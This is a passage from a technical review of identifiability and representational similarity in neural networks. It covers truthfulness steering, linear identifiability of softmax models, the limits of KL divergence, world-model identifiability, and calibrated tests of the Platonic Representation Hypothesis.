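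| Change to the activations | Accuracy (%) | Loss on ordinary text | Divergence from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 27.0 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Average difference | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5 | 2.61 | 0.41 |

The steering matrix improves on the average difference by 0.7 points, or about six questions, and disturbs the model more. Rajendran and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a direction related to truthfulness exists in this model and affects its answers. It provides little evidence that the direction is unique, because the method estimates it from the model's activations and could do the same with any linear recoding of them. Li and colleagues had also found that after they removed the best direction for truth, a second direction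 at right angles to it was still informative. Truthfulness may therefore be a combination of several atoms.

### When the environments vary too little

Yi and colleagues place many of these results in a common framework, the concept modulation model. An attribute such as an environment label selects a setting, the setting determines the distribution of the latent concepts, and the concepts generate the observations. The main tool is again the log ratio of the concepts' densities under two attributes. If two models fit the same data, some invertible map between their latent spaces must preserve all of these ratios. Identifiability then depends on how many maps preserve them.

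Their main example multiplies the concepts' density by exp(λ·c), where c is the vector of concepts and λ depends on the attribute. If the differences in λ between environments span the latent space, the data determine the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift. This result is weaker than that of Rajendran and colleagues, whose filters add squared terms and act on different atoms in different datasets.

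The framework also covers environments that vary too little to determine the whole latent space, as those in a web corpus probably do. If the differences in λ span only some directions, the data still determine the part of the latent space along those directions, up to a linear map and a shift, but the rest can be arbitrary. A corpus whose sources shift 50 directions of a 1,000-dimensional space would constrain only 50 dimensions, however many documents it contained. A broad corpus could therefore fix some of a model's concepts and leave others undetermined.

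Agreement on the training environments does not guarantee agreement on new ones. In this example, λ for an unseen attribute can change without affecting any of the observed data. Yi and colleagues prove that agreement does extend to new attributes if their effects combine in a sufficiently regular way. For example, if ten factors can each be present or absent, and they affect the log density only individually and in pairs, then observing the 56 combinations with at most two present determines the density for all 1,024. But we can't tell from those 56 whether three factors together have an additional effect.

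### Experiments that vary the diversity of training

A direct test of premise 1 would vary the diversity of the training data, keep the quantity fixed and compare the resulting representations. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) reports an experiment that did the first two of these. The experimenters trained networks on 10, 20 or 50 per cent of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, keeping either all the classes with fewer images of each or fewer classes with all their images. They measured how well the networks' features worked on other tasks, which does not show whether different networks had learned the same features.

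*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares four networks with the same architecture and training objective, using a score for how widely each network's features recur in other vision models. The score was 0.056 for the network trained on faces, 0.086 for the one trained on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for the two trained on varied objects. This order fits premise 1, but the datasets also differed in size, so the comparison cannot show that diversity caused the differences in score.

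Other experiments keep the images fixed and vary the tasks. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) trained networks on either one artificial task or ten at once, using three collections of images with known factors. The ten-task networks scored higher on standard measures of disentanglement, and in almost every case even the best single-task average was more than one standard deviation lower. This is surprising because each task had its own four-layer network on top of the shared representation, which could have undone many recodings. But the ten-task networks also received ten times as many labels per image. They may have scored higher partly because they retained information about more of the factors, since a factor missing from the representation also lowers these scores.

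Variety in the inputs can matter even when each network has only one task. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, trained networks on the same computer-generated images to estimate different properties, such as an object's distance, rotation or category. Networks trained on different properties often had early and middle layers as similar as those of two networks trained on the same property from different random starting points, although their last layers diverged. Xie and colleagues also found that varying the other properties in the training images helps a network represent them even though it never has to estimate them, which partly explains the similarity.

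The city experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* is the clearest evidence that task diversity itself matters. Among models with no task in common, learning two or three tasks instead of one raised the similarity of the middle and later layers to about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The single-task models also reached high accuracy, and their representations stopped changing early in training, which suggests that they were not merely undertrained. The third task added little similarity in most layers, as we would expect from the theorem for linear tasks in a world with only two coordinates, although these models were not linear. The similarity score ignores rotations, so it cannot show whether the extra tasks also made the models agree on the axes.

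## What a model's predictions determine about its internal representations

The theorem for linear tasks applies almost unchanged to language models, because a model's last step is a set of linear tasks, one for each word it might predict.

A next-token predictor reads a text x and gives a probability to every token y (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its layers turn the text into a vector f(x), the embedding. The model also has a vector g(y) for each token, the unembedding. The softmax formula combines them:

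p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form, as do ordinary image classifiers. They prove that if two such models make identical predictions, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, however different their earlier layers are.

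### From predictions to the last layer

The proof divides the probability of one token by that of another. The sum in the formula cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), which is linear in the embedding.

Suppose a model's embedding has two coordinates, f₁ and f₂, and three tokens have the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The log ratio of the second token's probability to the first's is then f₁, and the log ratio of the third's to the first's is f₂. In another model, with embedding coordinates f₁′ and f₂′, the same tokens have the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the log ratios are f₁′ + f₂′ and f₁′ − f₂′. If the two models always make the same predictions, then f₁ = f₁′ + f₂′ and f₂ = f₁′ − f₂′, so an invertible linear map takes the second model's embedding to the first's.

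For d coordinates, the proof needs d equations of this kind. Roeder and colleagues therefore assume a diversity condition, which requires the differences between unembeddings to point in d independent directions. This requires at least d + 1 possible outputs. A classifier with three classes and ten coordinates cannot meet the condition, because its predictions depend on only two directions of the embedding and do not change when the embedding varies along the other eight. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily meets the condition, with about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand coordinates.

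The condition concerns the variety of outputs, not of data sources. A model trained only on legal contracts could have as large a vocabulary as one trained on the whole web. Broad data help because the equations hold only for texts on which the two models make the same predictions. If the models agree only on contracts, the linear relation is guaranteed only for contracts. If they agree on a wider range of texts, the same relation holds for all of them.

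The theorem assumes nothing about what generated the text, so it establishes statistical identifiability but not structural identifiability. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, the embeddings of separately trained models came closer to being linearly related as dataset size, network size and training time increased.

### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or none

A linear map can change every coordinate, but it preserves some relations between vectors. Researchers have often found that the difference between a language model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Such patterns are a common reason for believing that a model has a direction for a concept, in this case the superlative.

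Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, show that this kind of parallelism depends only on the model's predictions, provided the diversity condition holds. The two differences between unembeddings are parallel if and only if

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β · log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x, with the same nonzero constant β. If β = 1, any text that makes "easiest" four times as likely as "easy" must also make "luckiest" four times as likely as "lucky". Two models with identical predictions must therefore both have the parallelism or both lack it.

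A text can be followed by a question about it, such as "All roads lead to Rome" followed by "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the embedding of the text with the question is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant, at least in the directions that affect the answer. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then calculate how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if someone asked the question. Marconato and colleagues' main theorem is that either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, provided the property involves only the parts of the representation that affect predictions.

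That proviso matters when the diversity condition fails. If an embedding has three coordinates but the unembeddings differ in only two, the third coordinate has no effect on the predictions and can be any function of the text. Parallelism is then guaranteed only within the other two coordinates. Researchers usually see parallel differences when they plot the directions in which the vectors vary most, and large arbitrary distortions would dominate such plots. Marconato and colleagues conclude that either the diversity condition holds in these models or something about training keeps the distortions small, but the theorem does not determine which.

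It also does not explain why linear properties arise, or require them to be meaningful. The representations of four random strings of letters could have parallel differences too. If the parallels involving "easy" and "lucky" are more meaningful, the reason is a regularity in how people write.

### When predictions are close but not identical

Two separately trained models almost never make identical predictions. The usual measure of how much their predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Ordinary training minimizes the KL divergence between the data and the model, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

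Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions guarantees almost nothing about their representations. The divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' embeddings are far from linearly related. They prove this by rearranging the classes. Suppose a classifier with two coordinates places pictures of cats north of the origin, dogs east, cars south and ships west, all at distance 1. The unembedding of each class points in the same direction as its pictures and has length ρ. A second classifier swaps dogs and cars, moving both the pictures and the unembeddings. Cats and cars are opposite each other in the first classifier, so a linear map would have to send them to opposite points. They are at right angles in the second classifier, so no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second.

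For a picture of a cat, both classifiers give "cat" the same high probability. They differ only in whether "dog" or "car" is the less likely mistake. With ρ = 3, the probability of "cat" is 91 per cent and the KL divergence is 0.13. With ρ = 10, the probability of "cat" exceeds 99.9 per cent and the divergence falls to 0.0005, although each classifier's embeddings of the pictures are unchanged. In a similar simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related embeddings, never rose above 0.001.

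The KL divergence stays small despite the rearrangement because it gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. With ρ = 10, one classifier gives "dog" a probability of one in 22,000 and the other gives it one in 485 million. This difference hardly affects the average, but the embedding depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ greatly. If every training input has only one correct label, both classifiers can also come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the linear identifiability theorem applies even approximately.

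Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers with two-coordinate embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. So models that are about equally good can arrange the same classes differently. This is not an example of the theorem, however, because the KL divergence between the models was large, at about 1.1.

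Two coordinates make such rearrangements especially likely, because ten classes then tend to form a ring in which the order matters. With nine coordinates, all ten classes could be equally far apart, so a linear map could produce any reordering. Language models have many more tokens than coordinates, so they cannot avoid the problem this way.

### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance, based on log probabilities, that does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. For each class, they take the difference between the two models' log probabilities, after rescaling, and measure how much it varies across inputs. They make a similar comparison for each input across classes, and the distance is essentially the largest of these values. If the distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M coordinates, the dissimilarity between the representations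 is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. With two coordinates, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25. The CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative. With a thousand coordinates, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

A simpler distance is the root mean squared difference between the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) that enter the softmax. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small logit distance also implies nearly linearly related embeddings. The KL divergence limits this distance only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and the squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would limit the squared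 distance only to about 23,000, which is too large to be useful in practice.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions, usually by minimizing the KL divergence. In experiments on image data, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher's embeddings. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts much better. A developer therefore cannot assume that a concept a probe can read from the teacher can also be read from the student just because the two models give similar answers.

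Training may favour similar representations even where the loss does not require them. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their direction from the centre, using five widths and twenty random seeds per width. Among the networks that reached 90 per cent accuracy, wider ones were more similar to one another in both their log probabilities and their representations. The task was the same at every width, so this tendency came from the networks and their training rather than from more varied data.

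### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often read or edit concepts in a network's middle layers, where the remaining layers are not linear. Nelson and colleagues extend identifiability to the middle layers by limiting how much the later layers can stretch or compress distances.

The condition is that the later layers are locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L. This means that the distance between the outputs for two nearby activations must be between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the distance between the activations. With L = 0.1, the range is 0.91 to 1.1 times. The condition excludes layers that ignore a direction, and many of the recodings that make internal coordinates arbitrary. For example, if one training run tripled a coordinate, its later layers would have to shrink it by the same factor to give the same output, which the condition forbids when L is small.

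Suppose two runs produce the same outputs. We can follow an activation in the first run forward to its output, then work backwards from that output to the activation in the second run. Each half of this journey changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole map between the two layers changes them by at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to a rigid motion, meaning a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the two representations agree up to a rigid motion and an error of at most

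c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the representation and c depends on the number of coordinates.

This numerical guarantee is very weak. With three coordinates, c is about 18.8, so even L = 0.01 allows an error of 2.7 times the diameter. The later layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014 per cent to reduce the limit to a tenth of the diameter, and c grows with the number of coordinates. The proof also requires the activations to fill a convex region, which is impossible to do exactly with a finite set of possible texts. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their distance condition is hard to test, but argue that common methods for stabilizing training bring networks closer to meeting it. In small autoencoders, they could control the limit on distortion directly, and it predicted how closely pairs of runs agreed.

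If a representation is known only up to a rigid motion, its coordinates are still arbitrary. To settle them, Nelson and colleagues first transform the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces any remaining linear ambiguity to a rotation. They then choose the rotation using independent component analysis (ICA). If ICA's measure of independence has a clear optimum, two nearly matching representations end up with nearly matching coordinates, apart from order and sign. This can work even if the coordinates aren't truly independent, but it fails if the representation is Gaussian.

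The method only partly worked on pairs of pretrained models. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 22 per cent of the representation's diameter after the best reordering of coordinates, 15 per cent after the best rigid motion and 13 per cent after the best linear map. ICA reduced it to 20 per cent without using any matched examples, a quarter of the improvement from the best rigid motion. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images, ICA achieved 59 per cent of the improvement from the best rigid motion.

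### From agreement to the causes of the data

Nelson and colleagues prove that the coordinates also match the latent variables behind the data if three further assumptions hold: the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the model reconstructs its input perfectly, and the mixing function that generated the data also nearly preserves distances. The last assumption lets the theorem avoid the impossibility results for a single source of data, which apply when the mixing function can distort distances in any way.

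A white square moving across a black image satisfies the distance assumption. Each small step to the right turns a strip of pixels white on the square's right side and a strip of the same size black on its left, so equal movements produce equal changes in the image wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, the same movement changes more pixels when the square is large, but the distortion is limited as long as the range of sizes is limited.

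The most practical test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Such images contain batch effects, which are differences between microscopes or laboratories that are unrelated to biology. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise whether an experimenter had disrupted a particular gene, then tested them on plates of cells left out of training. For three of the six genes, the table below gives the probability that a classifier ranks a disrupted sample above a normal one.

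| Gene | Original coordinates | Rescaled | Rescaled, then ICA | Rescaled, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA had the highest score for all six genes, although its advantage over rescaling alone was at most 0.025. The random rotations kept the same information but did worse than ICA, so the choice of axes mattered. This type of classifier uses one coordinate at a time, so it benefits when a biological effect is concentrated in a few coordinates. ICA concentrated these effects, but no one knows the true latent variables behind the images, so the experiment cannot establish that ICA recovered them.

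### World models

Stronger guarantees are possible when a model learns from how the world changes over time. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns similar representations for related observations, such as successive video frames. A network could do this by giving every observation the same representation. LeJEPA prevents that by also pushing the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

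Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that LeJEPA recovers the latent variables up to rotations and reflections, under certain assumptions. The latent variables must be independent and Gaussian, and each must keep a fraction ρ of its value from one observation to the next while random noise replaces the rest. An unknown nonlinear function turns the variables into observations. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, but took some standard background results as given.

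The proof splits each coordinate of the representation into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order functions of the latent variables. The correlation between successive observations is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. Any nonlinear part therefore makes successive representations less similar, so the best representation is purely linear. The Gaussian requirement then restricts the linear map to a rotation or reflection.

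Conversely, Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging distributions and additive noise, only those with Gaussian latent variables make every optimal representation linear. Linear ICA, by contrast, fails only when the variables are Gaussian, so it cannot remove the remaining rotation. The rotation is a problem for someone who wants one coordinate per concept, but Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner that uses only distances between states would find the same plans as in the true latent space.

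Their experiments show how much depends on the way the data cover the world. They trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the random Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear map between the true angles and the representation explained up to 95 per cent of the variance. When the images came from an arm that had learned to reach for targets, the latent variables never explained more than about half of the variance in the representation. Only the movements differed between the two cases, but the goal-directed movements violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

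Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add actions to this setup. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the model learns to predict the next state's representation. They prove that, under two further conditions, training recovers both the state and the effects of actions, up to the same rotation or reflection for both.

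The first condition is that no latent variable is much harder to predict than the others. If the current state and action predict 90 per cent of one variable's variance and 70 per cent of another's, they could predict 81 per cent of the variance of the first variable's square, making the square easier to predict than the second variable. The guarantee then fails, because the model might represent a nonlinear function of an easy variable instead of a harder variable.

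The second condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the next state is 0.5 times the current state plus the action, and the agent's action is always 0.3 times the current state. The next state is then 0.8 times the current one, apart from noise. A model that ignores the action and multiplies the state by 0.8 would predict these data as well as the correct model. But if the state is 1 and the action is 0, it predicts 0.8 when the correct answer is 0.5.

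In principle, even a little variation in the actions removes the ambiguity. But Zhang and colleagues show that when actions vary only slightly in some direction, a model with a small training error can have a much larger error in predicting what other actions would have done. The factor by which the error can grow is inversely proportional to the amount of variation in that direction. Recordings of careful drivers could have this problem no matter how many roads they cover, because careful drivers nearly always brake in the same situations.

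## Whether different models come to represent inputs alike

The theorems about predictors assume conditions that are hard to check in a large network. A more direct approach is to give existing models the same inputs and measure how similar their representations are.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues relied on such measurements when they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different networks are converging, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of input. They offered multitask scaling as one explanation for the convergence, but the convergence itself is an empirical claim.

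One experiment grouped 78 vision models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could do, then compared how the models in each group arranged a set of photographs of places. The most capable models arranged them in similar ways, while the weaker models varied more.

Another experiment compared how vision models represent pictures from Wikipedia with how language models represent their captions. If the two represent inputs alike, pictures that are close together in the vision model should have captions that are close together in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. The match was closest for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with captions, and it weakened when CLIP was fine-tuned to classify images.

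Huh and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. The combined network still performed well, even though one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places.

### Two measures of similarity

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares lists of neighbours. For each input i, N_A(i) is the set of k inputs that model A places closest to it, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

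(1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where n is the number of inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10. Identical lists give a score of 1, and unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all n inputs at once. For each model, it subtracts the average activation from the representations, then takes the inner product of every pair to form an n × n table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables, treated as long vectors. Like the neighbour score, it doesn't change when a representation is rotated or multiplied by a constant.

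Suppose a model represents six pictures by one number each: 0 and 1 for two cats, 10 and 11 for two cars, and 20 and 21 for two ships. A second model gives the cars 20 and 21 and the ships 10 and 11. In both models, each picture's nearest neighbour is the other picture of the same kind, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. With only one coordinate, CKA equals the squared correlation, which is 0.25 here.

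CKA can also be high when the neighbour score is low. Suppose a model places four pictures of cats at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and four pictures of cars at 100, 101, 103 and 104. If another model swaps the middle two pictures in each group, every picture's nearest neighbour changes and the neighbour score is 0. CKA is still above 0.99, because the large gap between cats and cars dominates it.

The scores between vision and language models are low in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The score was 0.135, so the models shared on average 1.35 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, which is about 14 times the chance level.

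The trend with capability also depended on the measure from the start. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, note that Huh and colleagues reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher scores without being any more alike. One cause is width. For two unrelated representations, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected CKA as

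√(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10 if both have 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if both have 400. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

Deeper models also tend to get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores to choose from, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

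To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the highest score across all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that about 5 per cent of these highest scores exceeded. For an original score s, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions of the same kind as Huh and colleagues' data. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models' representations matched on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between close neighbours. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis,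 that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

### Larger collections of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very near. For a picture of a car, two models may share a nearest neighbour because the collection contains only one other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

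Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original pictures but searched for their neighbours in collections of one million and 15 million. In the largest collection, the score between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the drop was specific to comparisons between images and text. When k was always 1 per cent of the collection, the scores for images and text stayed stable. Vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, but finer distinctions within them much less so.

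Short captions are only part of the reason. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. The finer distinctions are consistent within each kind of model, so they aren't just noise, but they differ between the two kinds. For example, language models from different families arranged descriptions within the same category in very similar ways, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between their distances.

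Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, some of them recent. It partly had for two measures close to ordinary language modelling. For tests of reasoning and general knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement worse than the newer models' average did, so agreement seemed to have levelled off. However, the vision models were all versions of DINOv2, so agreement might still increase if both kinds of model improved together.

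### Neighbours, trees and distances

Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on the size of the similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores the size of the similarities. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

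The tree score generally rose with model size even after calibration, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi et al. prove that the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links in their tests, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score with k = 1. Other links were also shared more often than chance would predict in nearly all pairs, but this sharing showed no established trend with model size.

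You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the models disagreed about its length. If the two lengths differ by a factor r, the weight is exp(−|log r|/t), so a smaller t penalises the same disagreement more. For a difference of 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value at these values of t, and the tree score fell by similar amounts.

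A stricter rule must lower the scores, so we can conclude little about convergence from the drop alone. The effect of model size is more informative. Larger models were more alike in which inputs they grouped together, but this trend was weaker when the distances also had to match.

### Why the studies disagree

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach conflicting conclusions partly because some use stricter criteria than others. If two models agree on all distances between inputs, they must also agree on their order, and therefore on every input's list of neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. The Platonic hypothesis in its ideal form implies agreement on all distances, but most of the evidence for it concerns neighbours.

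The test also becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1 per cent, while ten out of a million are the closest 0.001 per cent. Shi and colleagues measured this effect with collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures and k = 10. For pairs of one vision model and one language model, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for language models that differed only in their random starting points. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop found by Koepke and colleagues to this effect. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' own interpretation, since both groups find that representations of images and text agree at a coarse scale and much less at a fine one.

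The dispute over CKA is harder to settle, because calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model's highest CKA is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the larger model appears less similar even though its raw CKA is higher. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold closely follows the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the highest agreement occurs in other layers. One such layer can therefore lower the whole model's calibrated score.

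The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA across layers in four model families.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

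The seemingly dramatic reversal for LLaMA-1 and the result for OpenLLaMA each come from only three model sizes, too few for either trend to be statistically significant. In Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold, calibration hardly changed the trend.

When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer of each model in advance, the trend in CKA kept its sign after calibration in all four families. The loss of the trend may therefore come from choosing the highest score before correcting it, so they consider global convergence an open question.

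But their results don't establish global convergence either. Huh and colleagues had limited unusually large activations before comparing models. With this step, the correlations with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When Shi and colleagues left it out, they fell to −1.00 and −0.92. Even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values.

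Shi and colleagues also checked whether vision and language models agree on the order of distances and differ only in how they stretch them. A curve that allowed any such stretching explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight line did. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which inputs are closer together.

### Untrained models and shared inputs

Shuffling shows whether two models' representations are more alike than they would be by chance, but not whether training made them alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. The neighbour score was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592 for untrained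 ones.

An untrained network can preserve similarities already present in its input. Two questions that share many words may produce similar activations even with random weights, and all these models are transformers, which process text in broadly the same way. Shuffling the inputs destroys the resulting agreement between models along with any that comes from training, so calibration doesn't remove it from the final score. A high CKA between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same concepts.

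Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. Their comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the hypothesis is about whether trained models become more alike as they improve. Training could replace a large but superficial similarity with a smaller one that reflects the meaning of the text, and CKA would still fall. The result is also weaker evidence about pictures and captions, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model do not receive the same input.

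Similar representations also don't indicate that models are right. Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on questions that most of the models got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

The models' representations were similar mainly in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The low value in the later layers is consistent with Roeder and colleagues' theorem, which allows the final representations to differ by any invertible linear map, because such a map can greatly lower CKA.

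### Breadth, size and shared data

Huh and colleagues found that vision models capable of more tasks had more similar representations, as premise 2 predicts. But those models also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, crystalline materials or proteins. Some models take a chemical formula as text input, while others take the positions of atoms in space. On materials similar to those in their training data, models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the best model. Models with different architectures trained on the same data had more similar representations than models with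 the same architecture trained on different data.

The pattern changed on large molecules unlike the materials that most of these models were trained on. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and now clustered by architecture. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks important chemical features. Models' representations can therefore be similar because they all lack the same information.

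Breadth of training may matter separately, because accuracy on a narrow range of inputs was not enough to give one model the common representation. MACE-OFF, which was trained on a single collection of molecules, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented them differently from the other strong models. It also did much worse than one of those models on a more varied chemical benchmark.

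Edamadaka and colleagues recommend more diverse training data, but they did not vary diversity on its own. On materials, the other models' representations approached those of UMA Medium, which was trained on five data sets. UMA Medium was also nearly nine times as large as the next-largest model that works from atomic positions.

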